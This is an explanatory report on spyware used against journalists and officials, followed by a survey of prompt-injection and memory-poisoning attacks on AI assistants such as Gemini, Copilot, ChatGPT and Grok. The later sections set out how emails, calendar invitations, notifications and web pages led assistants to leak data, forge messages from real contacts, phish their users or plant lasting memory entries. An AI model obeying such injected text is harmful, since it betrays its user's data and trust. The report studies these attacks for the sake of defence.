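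Discover-Tech won about 442 million ad slots between March and June 2026, according to Kaňuchová, and Smalley reports that its ads appeared on networks at NATO and dozens of government agencies. An ad on a network is not evidence of a break-in there. The company also used its ads to track people, as Satter (2026) notes in *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*. Smalley found no figure in the research for how many officials' devices were compromised. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* calls no-click advertising malware "extremely unusual".

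The discovery depended partly on Discover-Tech's carelessness. Eldin (2026) writes in *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera’s Computers* that Al Jazeera's own security team noticed the intrusion and gave its logs to Citizen Lab. Eldin, a former Al Jazeera journalist whose post is openly partisan, gives no source for this. Kaňuchová reports that Citizen Lab could also analyze nearly four billion bidding records because Discover-Tech had left its databases exposed.

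Al Jazeera had faced a similar attack before. Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) documented the hacking of 36 staff phones with Pegasus, apparently through iMessage. The newsroom was still a target years later, though possibly of different attackers, and fixing the iMessage flaw had not protected it from attacks delivered through ads.

Intellexa, which sold Predator, had planned to use advertising in much the same way. Its system, Aladdin, became public through leaked company files, which Amnesty International judges genuine with high confidence in *To Catch a Predator* (2025). According to CyberInsider's *Intellexa Predator spyware infects phones via ads and 2G exploits*, the files describe an ad that infects a phone as soon as its owner views it. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* identifies advertising companies that may have been involved and a 2022 invoice for a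 proof of concept. This is good evidence that Intellexa was developing Aladdin, but it does not identify any victims or what they lost.

Citizen Lab suspects that in 2021 attackers installed spyware from QuaDream, another Israeli company, by sending calendar invitations that iPhones processed without notifying their owners. In 2023, using spyware samples from Microsoft, it identified at least five victims, including journalists, opposition politicians and a worker at a nongovernmental organization. The spyware could record calls, use the camera and search files. It also tried to erase itself, but the cleanup left traces that helped the researchers find victims. Researchers have since tested calendar invitations as a route into AI assistants.

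### Places the target passes through

Travelers often have little choice about which network they use. The group Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran an operation through hotel Wi-Fi, an approach more than a decade old. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a group it named Darkhotel, which targeted business executives traveling in Asia. After logging in to the hotel's network, guests saw an offer to update familiar software. Accepting it installed a program that could lead to the theft of passwords and business documents.

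Attackers can use a mobile network in the same way. Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of Egypt's parliament, announced in 2023 that he planned to run for president. When he visited certain unencrypted websites over his Vodafone Egypt connection, equipment on the network silently redirected his phone to a site intended to install Predator. Citizen Lab discovered this after Eltantawy, who had grown worried about his phone's security, asked the group to examine it.

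An attacker who reaches a target through a place they visit needs to know where the target will be, but may not need to know much about their correspondence. A published conference program or campaign schedule could be enough. A threat model for someone who travels for work should therefore cover their travel as well as their email.

### Access through software on the device

Phone spyware can collect almost everything the phone's owner sees or says, but some spyware runs only in the phone's working memory, so a restart removes it. The operator then has to infect the phone again, and an update installed in the meantime may prevent this.

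Pegasus infected Stelios Kouloglou's phone twice. A restart may have removed the spyware after the first infection, but the evidence does not establish this. Even a short infection could have been valuable. Citizen Lab found that the attackers could have had access to confidential documents and his committee's deliberations.

Spyware can also work from inside an app the target trusts. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) reports clear signs that Paragon's spyware had been loaded into WhatsApp and other apps on several Android phones in Italy. Encryption protects a WhatsApp message between phones, but the app has to decrypt the message to display it, so spyware inside the app can read it. The owners learned from WhatsApp's warnings that they were targets.

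An attacker may need very little malware to keep access to a computer. The China-linked group that impersonated the committee chair kept access through a remote-connection feature in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular code editor. Security software has more trouble detecting intruders who use a legitimate tool, particularly if the organization's own staff use it too.

Attackers who get into a device can also get into its owner's accounts. QuaDream's spyware could generate login codes for the phone owner's iCloud account, including codes for future dates. Citizen Lab suspects this let operators keep copying data from Apple's servers without relying on the phone.

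### Access through the account

Scott-Railton told CyberScoop that companies have become better at detecting hacking and users better at recognizing ordinary phishing. Skilled groups have responded by looking for other ways into accounts, including app-specific passwords.

Cleaning Giles's computer would not have ended the attacker's access, because the new passwords worked from anywhere. In the PDF, the attacker also told him to label the password with what looked like a State Department address. The label had no technical effect, but it would have made the entry look harmless if he had later checked his settings.

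Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp let people link a laptop to their account and read messages there as well as on their phone. In February 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that Russia-aligned groups were tricking Signal users, including Ukrainian soldiers, into linking a device the attackers controlled. The target scanned a code presented as, for example, a group invitation, and from then on the attacker received new messages at the same time as the target. The attackers did not have to break Signal's encryption or put spyware on the phone, and the researchers warned that such access could go unnoticed for long periods. The attacks that Computer Weekly reported in 2026 suggest that the method is still useful.

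Work accounts have a similar weakness, because many employers let staff register a phone or laptop as a trusted device. In April 2025 the US security company Volexity described suspected Russian attackers who contacted people working on Ukraine and human rights and invited them to online meetings with European officials. One group used a hacked Ukrainian government email account to make its invitation more convincing. The target signed in through a real Microsoft page and sent the attackers a code, supposedly to join the meeting. The attackers used the code to register their own device, persuaded the target to approve a login request and then downloaded the target's email.

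The four kinds of access call for different checks.

| How access lasts | Does restarting the phone end it? | Where someone might notice it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware on the phone | Sometimes | A company's warning or a forensic examination | A restart in some cases; an update can prevent reinfection |
| App-specific password | No | The account's security settings | Deleting the password |
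| Linked messaging device | No | The app's list of linked devices | Unlinking the device |
| Registered device | No | The work account's list of devices | Removing the device and ending its sessions |

None of these steps recovers data the attacker has already copied. After removing an unfamiliar device, the user still has to work out which messages it received and who may need a warning.

### Features a defender can recognize

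The attackers who wrote to their targets usually relied on someone else's authority, such as that of the State Department, a congressional committee or a European official. Discover-Tech, which had to convince people in the advertising industry, also benefited from others' authority. Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, listed it as certified or approved from 2020 until October 2026. Kaňuchová reports that such listings depend mainly on what companies say about themselves. An official address or a supplier's approved status is therefore weak evidence that the content is safe.

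The lures also fit the targets' work. Giles often received invitations to consultations, trade experts comment on legislation, and Uyghur organizations need software in their language. Advice to distrust unusual messages would not have helped, because these looked routine. Journalists have the added problem of depending on messages from people they don't know.

The request itself is a better warning sign. Scott-Railton and colleagues advise people to confirm who they are dealing with whenever someone asks them to share account information or change a setting. The confirmation should go through a separate channel, such as a phone call to the person's workplace. A call to the State Department would probably have exposed "Claudie S. Weber", and questions to the congressional committee exposed the emails sent in its chair's name. Replying to everyone on the original email would not have worked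 for Giles, because the attacker had chosen the other addresses.

Many of these attacks also relied on legitimate features working as intended. App-specific passwords let a program read mail, linked devices receive messages, and advertising exchanges choose who sees an ad. A malware scan may find nothing when the only problem is who has access. People can check their app-specific passwords and linked devices without a forensic expert's help, and an unfamiliar entry deserves attention even if its name looks official.

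Vigilance does little against an attack delivered silently, because the target sees no message to question. Software updates can help by fixing security flaws, but the target often depends on someone else to notice the attack. Google detected the intrusion into Giles's accounts, WhatsApp warned the Italian targets, and Al Jazeera's security team reportedly spotted the infections at the network. A warning is useful only if the person recognizes it and knows whom to contact. Kouloglou did not remember any of the warnings he was sent.

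## What published tests show about assistants

In 2025, researchers took control of an AI assistant using calendar invitations, which attackers had apparently used in 2021 to install QuaDream's spyware on iPhones. The researchers' invitations contained only text, and the assistant carried out the attack with permissions its owner had already granted.

These attacks were demonstrated in tests, whereas other injections have been found in real messages and web pages. The tests give a good idea of how a successful attack could harm a particular person, but little idea of how often one would succeed.

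### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini, Google's assistant, on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker who knows the target's email address, owns a laptop and has roughly the skills of a computer science graduate, but has no special training in attacking AI and no inside knowledge of Google's systems. Their examples include a boss, a spouse, a burglar and an obsessive fan. Any of the government attackers in the forensic record could carry out the same attacks.

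The attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation, or shares a document. An invitation works only if it reaches the target's calendar, and Google users can choose to have invitations added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Nassi and colleagues note that earlier contact with the target helps. An attacker who had corresponded with the target for weeks, as "Claudie S. Weber" did with Keir Giles, might already count as a known sender.

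The user then asks Gemini about upcoming meetings or recent mail. Most of the demonstrations also needed a second ordinary remark, such as thanking Gemini for its answer. The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because it requires some action from the user, but only something people do several times a day.

The study describes 14 scenarios in five classes and rates the risk of each.

| Threat class | What the attacker controls | Scenarios and ratings |
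|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The assistant's answers in one conversation | Offensive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | An entry in assistant memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The service the assistant was already reading | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different connected service | Opening the user's windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high) or lights (high) |
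| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Streaming video of the user (critical), taking emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical), taking meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

The researchers did not demonstrate all 14 themselves. The disinformation scenario comes from earlier work by Johann Rehberger. The worm, which would spread through the victim's contacts, is described only as something an attacker could build. Some demonstrations were also narrower than their labels suggest. The email theft sent out only the subject line of one message, and the meeting theft only the titles of six test events.

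The ratings combine impact with likelihood, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the highest of four scores, for financial, operational, physical or psychological, and privacy harm. Likelihood is the average of six scores for how easy the attack is to mount, covering equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge of the target, preparation and the user's involvement. Most of the attacks average 2.5 out of 3, which puts them just inside the top category, "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the injected instructions, so "very likely" here means that the attack is easy to try. The study's headline figure is that 73 percent of the threats are high to critical, but its own ratings give 10 of 14, or 71 percent.

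The researchers assume in their ratings that the user is a private individual using Gemini for everyday tasks, which is a bigger problem for at-risk users. They treat the theft of meeting details as less serious than the theft of emails, but a meeting title in a reporter's calendar may contain a source's name. They rate the privacy harm of finding someone's approximate location as moderate, though for an exile in hiding it could be the worst outcome on the list. Raising either harm to the top of their scale makes the overall risk critical.

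Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In its response, which the paper reproduces, Google lists more frequent requests for the user's confirmation, stricter checks on links, and software that looks for hostile instructions in incoming content. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations, and deployed the protections to all users before publication. It calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on working products.

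### How much the user has to do

The protections Google designed against the first study's method blocked it every time SafeBreach, a security company where one of the study's researchers works, tried it again. But SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes another attack, through the notifications that appear on a phone when a message arrives. SafeBreach reported it to Google in August 2025, less than two months after Google responded to the first study.

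The attacker sends a message through WhatsApp, Signal, Slack, SMS or any other app that produces notifications. The user asks Gemini to read the notifications aloud, hears what seems to be a harmless question, and says yes. Gemini then treats the answer as permission for a different action, which in the tests included opening the user's windows and starting a video call. Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker is the sender.

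Gemini could also announce a message that nobody had written and attribute it to one of the user's real contacts. In one demonstration, the user heard a request, apparently from a manager, to upload research documents to a shared folder. The attacker did not need to know a contact's name, since Gemini could take one from the other notifications. Earlier attackers had to invent a State Department official or impersonate a member of Congress, but here the fake message came from an assistant the user already trusted. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had blocked the attacks. The fix was on Google's servers, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

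Other attacks needed no reply. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal data by sending one email with no attachment. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from the findings of Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the flaw. If the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering, Copilot could send the attacker information from the recipient's messages and files. The recipient saw at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft already had several safeguards against such attacks, and the email got past all of them.

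EchoLeak depended on the user more than zero-click spyware does, although security researchers call it a zero-click attack too. Pegasus can infect a phone while its owner is asleep, whereas the EchoLeak email did nothing until the recipient used Copilot. A person who seldom used Copilot, or never asked it anything that would bring up the email, was less exposed.

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports a similar result for Grok, xAI's assistant. The user asks Grok to summarize a web page, and Grok sends the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything the user has typed in that conversation. The user sees no warning. Adversa AI's headline refers to "chat histories", but the demonstration took only the current conversation. That could be very damaging if a reporter had been discussing a confidential document with Grok. Adversa AI told xAI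 about the flaw on June 3, 2026, and could still reproduce it on August 19. xAI had acknowledged the report but had not said when it would fix the flaw.

In *The AI Is the Phisher*, the security company Radware tested attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT that require more action from the user. The hostile instructions arrive in an email or a shared document. When the user asks an ordinary question, the assistant replies that the answer is ready behind a link. The user clicks the link and opens the file that downloads. In one version, the file was an imitation shopping page matched to the user's request, and it sent the attacker whatever the user typed, including a password and card details. In the other version, just opening the file sent out personal details the assistant already had, such as the user's home address, phone number and workplace. It also sent out when the user usually visited a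 café and returned home, which would be at least as useful as a password to someone planning to follow an activist.

OpenAI did not accept this as a new flaw. The company that handles its bug reports said OpenAI thought Radware had not shown how the attack differed from any other attempt to persuade someone to open a malicious file. The user still has to open the file, but people learn to be suspicious of files from strangers, and this one comes from their own assistant in answer to their question. Microsoft passed Radware's report to its product team. When Radware later repeated the tests, the attack no longer worked on either product, though neither company had told Radware of a specific fix.

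Other attacks begin when the user clicks a link to the assistant. Varonis, a data security company, found several in Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes Reprompt, which took the user's name, location and details of events mentioned in past chats, and kept running after the user closed the chat. A second flaw, SearchLeak, exposed emails, security codes and confidential files in the business version of Copilot. Microsoft fixed both.

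Varonis called SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, partly because the user had to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports both ratings. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for its customers as a whole, since most people ignore most suspicious links, but it is less reassuring for someone like Giles, whose attacker persuaded him to do something far more complicated than click. At-risk users should be careful about dismissing a flaw because its official score is medium.

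| Test | What the attacker sent | What the user did | What the attacker got | Did the effect outlast the conversation? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Asked a work question | Data from messages and files | The email stayed in the mailbox and could work again | Microsoft, May 2025 |
| Phone notifications, Gemini | A text or chat message | Asked for notifications and said yes | Control of apps and home devices; false messages | Yes, through memory and scheduled tasks | Google, confirmed November 2025 |
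| Phishing by Copilot and ChatGPT | An email or shared document | Asked a question, clicked and opened a file | Personal details, or whatever the user typed | Not shown | Stopped working by the time of a retest |
| Reprompt, Copilot | A link | Clicked once | Name, location, details from past chats | Yes, after the chat closed | Microsoft, by January 2026 |
| Grok | A web page | Asked for a summary | Name, rough location, prompts from that chat | Not shown | None confirmed; still worked August 19, 2026 |

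### False and hostile entries in memory

Most of these attacks end when the conversation ends or someone deletes the hostile message. An attack on the assistant's memory, which researchers call memory poisoning, can last much longer. The assistant reads hostile content once and saves something from it, and the saved entry then influences later, unrelated conversations.

A planted memory entry can be a false fact or a standing instruction about how to answer. In a harmless demonstration of a false fact, SafeBreach made Gemini remember that the user's name was Danny. It achieved an effect similar to a standing instruction with a scheduled task that told Gemini to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Because Gemini stores memories with the user's account, an attack that arrives on a phone can also affect Gemini's answers on that person's laptop or smart speaker.

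The clearest case involves Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a web page that planted a permanent entry in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The summary looked normal. Changing the password, ending all login sessions and re-enrolling the device, which are the usual steps after a break-in, did not remove the entry. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the only reliable remedy was to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand. Microsoft released a patch on August 18, 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported the flaw, and Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks.

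In one test, the planted entry led Copilot to tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. At-risk users depend heavily on security warnings, so an assistant that plays down those warnings could do them particular harm. The business version of Copilot did not have this flaw, but freelancers and volunteers often have only consumer accounts.

Unlike phone spyware, a false memory is stored in an account on the company's servers. Restarting or updating the phone does not affect it, and a new phone will load it as soon as the owner signs in. In this respect it resembles the app-specific passwords that Giles created. A patch that stops new false memories may also leave old ones in place.

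A planted memory entry also gives an attacker different powers from spyware such as Pegasus. The entry does nothing until the assistant runs, it can then use only what the assistant can reach, and the model may not act on it. But it can change what the target is told, whereas spyware mostly copies what the target already knows. An official could make a decision based on an answer influenced by an entry that an outsider planted weeks earlier.

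Memory entries are easier to inspect than spyware because anyone can open an assistant's memory settings and read them. Bad entries can still be hard to recognize. Most people would notice a wrong name, but they might miss a plausible false statement about which news outlets they trust, especially among dozens of entries the assistant saved by itself.

### How far documented attacks have gone

These cases are a small selection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and argues that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware, which it calls promptware. A kill chain is a list of the stages in an attack, from first access to final harm. Attackers can skip or combine stages.

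| Stage | Meaning for an assistant | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get past the model's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions make the assistant find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions can take effect again later | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions during the attack | 2 |
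| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, devices or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or causes other harm | 36 |

No case covered all seven stages. Three cases covered two stages, 11 covered three, 13 covered four and nine covered five. In total, 22 cases covered four or more, though the paper's abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one".

The figure of 36 out of 36 for the final stage reflects how the cases were chosen. Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" but do not explain how they searched for them or what they left out, and attacks that achieve nothing seldom become prominent. The counts therefore describe what successful attacks have included, and cannot be used to estimate what share of attempts succeed or how many attacks that enter an assistant's input go on to steal something. Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, also worked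 on several of the cases.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. The increase after 2023 is plausible because assistants gained memory and connectors, which gave attackers more to exploit. The later rise, from 58 to 71 percent, could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Seven of the 36 cases involve programming assistants, which few activists or officials use.

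The persistence figure combines two situations that call for different responses. In nine of the 17 cases, including EchoLeak and the calendar invitations, the hostile item stayed somewhere the assistant might read it again, such as a mailbox, and deleting it ends the threat. In six others, the attack changed something the assistant would load whatever the user asked, such as its memory, so deleting the original email or avoiding the original page would not end the threat. The remaining two cases used other means.

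Spyware operators routinely have command and control, which lets them look at what they have found and decide what to take next. Only two of the 36 cases, Reprompt and one from October 2024, gave an attacker anything similar through the assistant alone. The October 2024 case used a planted memory to make ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions. Without this ability, the attacker has to decide in advance what to ask for. That works better for finding any email that contains a password than for working out who a reporter's source is from months of correspondence.

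In a 2024 test, hostile instructions sent to an email assistant made it copy them into its outgoing messages, which spread them to other people's assistants. A source who emails a reporter could be exposed this way without being a target.

The list by Brodt and colleagues includes data theft from Bing Chat in 2023 and an August 2024 attack that took login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak was therefore not the first known case in which prompt injection stole data from a working product, as Reddy and Gujral claim, though it may have been the first that worked without the user clicking anything. The words "real-world" in the title of their paper refer to the product, since Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

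### What the tests leave out

Nassi and colleagues ran their experiments only on their own Gemini accounts. This was the ethical choice, but the people playing the victim knew what was supposed to happen, so they asked the right question and thanked Gemini at the right moment. Radware's tests similarly show that an assistant can offer its user a dangerous link, but not how many users would click it, open the file and type in a password. A real user might find the assistant's answer strange and stop.

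Researchers also simplify test conditions. For the video-call demonstration, SafeBreach changed the test phone's settings so that a trusted web address led to its own server. A real attacker would have needed control of a suitable website. SafeBreach says such control is not hard to get, and it may be right, but it did not demonstrate getting it.

Products change quickly, too. The Gemini that Nassi and colleagues attacked ran on models such as 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced, so their results are not evidence that the same invitation would work today. Fixing one attack also doesn't rule out similar ones, as the notification attack showed within months.

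Few of these reports give a success rate. A video of an attack proves only that it worked at least once. Adversa AI says that a related technique worked much less often against Gemini in August 2026 than in June, but gives no figures for either month. An at-risk user would need success rates to estimate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying.

Long-term effects are just as uncertain. Varonis found that a planted memory stays in Copilot until the user deletes it, but the demonstration did not address whether Copilot would still act on that memory after three months of ordinary use, with many genuine memories alongside it.

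Failed attempts are rarely published. The 2025 Gemini study included memory poisoning among its 14 scenarios, citing another researcher's earlier demonstration. SafeBreach did not disclose until 2026 that its team's own method had failed to make Gemini save anything to long-term memory. Earlier disclosure would have helped defenders, because the failure suggested that Google guarded memory more strictly than other features. Security companies such as SafeBreach, Varonis, Radware and Adversa AI have little reason to publicize failures, because alarming successes attract more customers. Their main findings are still credible, since Google and Microsoft confirmed several of them by issuing fixes.

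Some of these gaps make the threat look smaller than it is. The researchers generally used simple lures, such as a shopping page or a meeting invitation, and did not spend weeks studying one person's work and contacts. They also reported the flaws to the companies, which usually fixed them, whereas an attacker would have good reason to keep a flaw secret.

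## Real attacks so far and what could go unseen

Attackers have put instructions for AI systems into real web pages, emails and malware, and security companies have begun to collect examples. Most are crude, and they usually target any AI system that reads them rather than one person's assistant.

### Instructions on public web pages

In 2026 Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for phrases that often appear in injections. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people then checked the results.

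Many of the remaining injections were pranks, including one meant to make assistants tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary, recommend their business or stay away from the site. A smaller group of injections was malicious. Some were meant to make an assistant collect login details and email them to the attacker, and others to make it delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and it found few signs that attackers were using the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025.

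Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could amount to a few pages or a few thousand. Google describes the attempts at data theft as "a small number". The trend deserves attention, but it is a poor basis for estimating anyone's risk.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, and reviewed every match. More than half were false alarms. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two search services that scan for internet-connected machines supplied about 3,300 more.

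Site operators had placed 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Visitors, such as forum commenters, had added less than 2 percent. The rest came mainly from material that other people had put on a platform, such as job postings. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. Most of the injections were copies, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of cases.

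A reporter is therefore more likely to encounter an injection from a site owner who objects to AI companies than one from a spy. The reputation cases could still affect journalism. One site carried 541 copies of a text meant to make AI systems treat its pages as the authoritative source on a subject and distrust all others. An assistant that followed these instructions could give a reporter a slanted account of that subject, even though nobody had targeted the reporter.

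Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials to see whether 13 models would obey such text while summarizing a page. Compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its original structure, which helps a model tell the main text from everything else. These rates apply to mass-produced injections. An attacker who had studied the target and the assistant would probably do better, though the trials did not measure how much better.

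Both studies searched a public archive for familiar phrases, and Google notes that the archive leaves out most social media. An attacker targeting one reporter would be more likely to use a private email or a shared document, which neither study could have found, and could write the instructions to fit the pretext.

More recent reports describe attackers with clearer goals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for this kind of attack.

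Established companies have also used prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had sent them as an anti-abuse measure. An investigator who finds an injection seeking private data therefore cannot assume that a criminal or a government wrote it.

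### An email for the reader and the assistant

The observed case most similar to an attack on a reporter's inbox is a phishing email that the security company Barracuda described on October 7, 2026. The email contained a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarized the inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

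The recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to malware or stolen login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

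The assistant in this attack does not need permission to send anything. It only has to recommend the email, and the user then acts on it. Removing an assistant's outgoing routes would stop many of the data thefts shown in tests, but not this attack. Radware had demonstrated a similar attack by making assistants offer their users a dangerous link.

Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text instructing the summarizing AI to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The goal was money. The same approach could make a message from a supposed source seem urgent to a reporter, but that use is an inference.

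Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The published account names no victim and does not report that any assistant obeyed, so it is good evidence that attackers have tried this but does not show how often it works. Barracuda also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) was already promoting the company's email protection as a defense against threats such as prompt injection.

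### A Russia-aligned group and an AI scanner

The first attackers to try to hide malware from AI analysis may only have been experimenting. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a malware sample containing text meant to manipulate any AI model that examined it. The attempt failed against some of the models the researchers tested, and the sample looked like a prototype.

By June 2026, criminals were using similar text in working attacks. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes Python packages, some malicious and some legitimate, that carried it that month. Investigators linked earlier attacks in the same series to a criminal group called TeamPCP. After the source code of the group's malware leaked, anyone could copy the method, and attacks became harder to attribute.

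The security company ESET then found the technique in an attack by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, on a target in Ukraine. The group had added a decoy request for dangerous help to a malicious script. The request did nothing when the script ran, but was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code, which downloaded a program that only this group uses. ESET named the method GuardBreaker and called it a very simple attempt at prompt injection.

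Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* calls UAC-0099 "Russian state hackers". It notes that the group has previously broken into organizations and passed suitable targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET's "Russia-aligned" is more careful, but either way UAC-0099 appears to serve a state's interests.

GuardBreaker shows that such a group expected to meet AI in a target's defenses and was willing to use prompt injection against it, but not that the group could control someone's assistant. Making an assistant search a mailbox and send the results to a stranger is harder than making a scanner refuse to read a file, because developers try to prevent the former, while refusing is roughly what they trained the scanner to do when it sees a dangerous request. ESET does not report that the decoy succeeded even in causing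 a refusal. UAC-0099 also usually targets transportation and energy, rather than journalism or activism.

### What Google has reported about state groups

Google is well placed to notice state attacks on AI assistants because it runs Gemini and Gmail and investigates break-ins at other organizations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) said Google had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" by advanced persistent threat groups. Such groups are skilled attackers, often working for governments, who pursue chosen targets over long periods.

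Google Threat Intelligence Group repeats the statement later in the same edition, but only for frontier models (the most capable ones) and only for 2025. Both versions introduce a discussion of attempts to copy Google's models, so it is unclear whether a "direct attack" would include a hostile email sent to one Gemini user.

State groups appear in the February edition mainly as users of AI. The Iranian group APT42, for instance, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply, so the attack still relied on deceiving the person.

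The May 2026 edition neither repeats the February statement nor reports a state attack on a personal assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the leading models remained hard to compromise directly, so attackers were targeting the components around them, including connectors and add-on "skills". Its examples include malicious skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. Installing such a skill gives the attacker access without any hostile email. Google describes this route as opportunistic, though it could attract many kinds of attacker.

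Google Threat Intelligence Group published another edition on September 8, covering April to June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports that it describes prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners. The attacker, TeamPCP, is after money. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* also describes a Chinese state group that targeted AI research, rather than users' private correspondence, at North American academic, medical and military institutions.

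State-backed attackers have become more interested in AI systems since February, and GuardBreaker shows one Russia-aligned group using prompt injection. None of these accounts describes a government attacking a person through that person's AI assistant. Google would also be less able to see attacks on Copilot or ChatGPT than attacks on its own products.

### The search for a confirmed victim

News searches up to December 5, 2026 found no confirmed case in which an attacker used prompt injection against the AI assistant of a named journalist, activist or official. The searches did not cover everything published by Citizen Lab, Amnesty International or Access Now, a digital-rights group that helps activists with security problems. This result is provisional because one of these groups could well report a first case before the news does.

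Attackers may have had little need to target AI assistants. In the October 2026 campaign against US experts on AI policy, the attackers proposed collaborations and led their targets to websites that stole passwords. They approached fewer than ten people, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). The attackers went after passwords even though these experts were more likely than most people to use AI assistants.

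The Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 is an even better comparison, because its operators knew enough about AI to build agents that rewrote malware and would have had little trouble understanding prompt injection. But to read private messages, they linked their own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts to avoid being noticed. They targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way. For email, they abused the normal sign-in process for cloud accounts. Both methods give an attacker steadier and fuller access than prompt injection usually can.

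Anthropic's report lists prompt injection among the methods that opportunistic criminals use against installations of OpenClaw and of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to different AI models. Some activists and reporters may run such tools, but the criminals are looking for any exposed system.

### Evidence on a phone and evidence in an assistant

An attack on an assistant could also have gone unrecognized. Assistants do most of their work on a company's servers, so the phone examinations that uncover spyware may reveal very little about such an attack. The comparison below is partly inferred from how assistants work, and the details vary by product and settings.

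| Place to look | What it could show | Who can usually see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone logs and files | Spyware or contact with its servers | The owner and a lab the owner asks for help | Phones overwrite logs, and spyware may erase its traces |
| Mailbox, calendar or shared folder | The hostile message | The user, and often an employer for work accounts | It proves an attempt, not a success |
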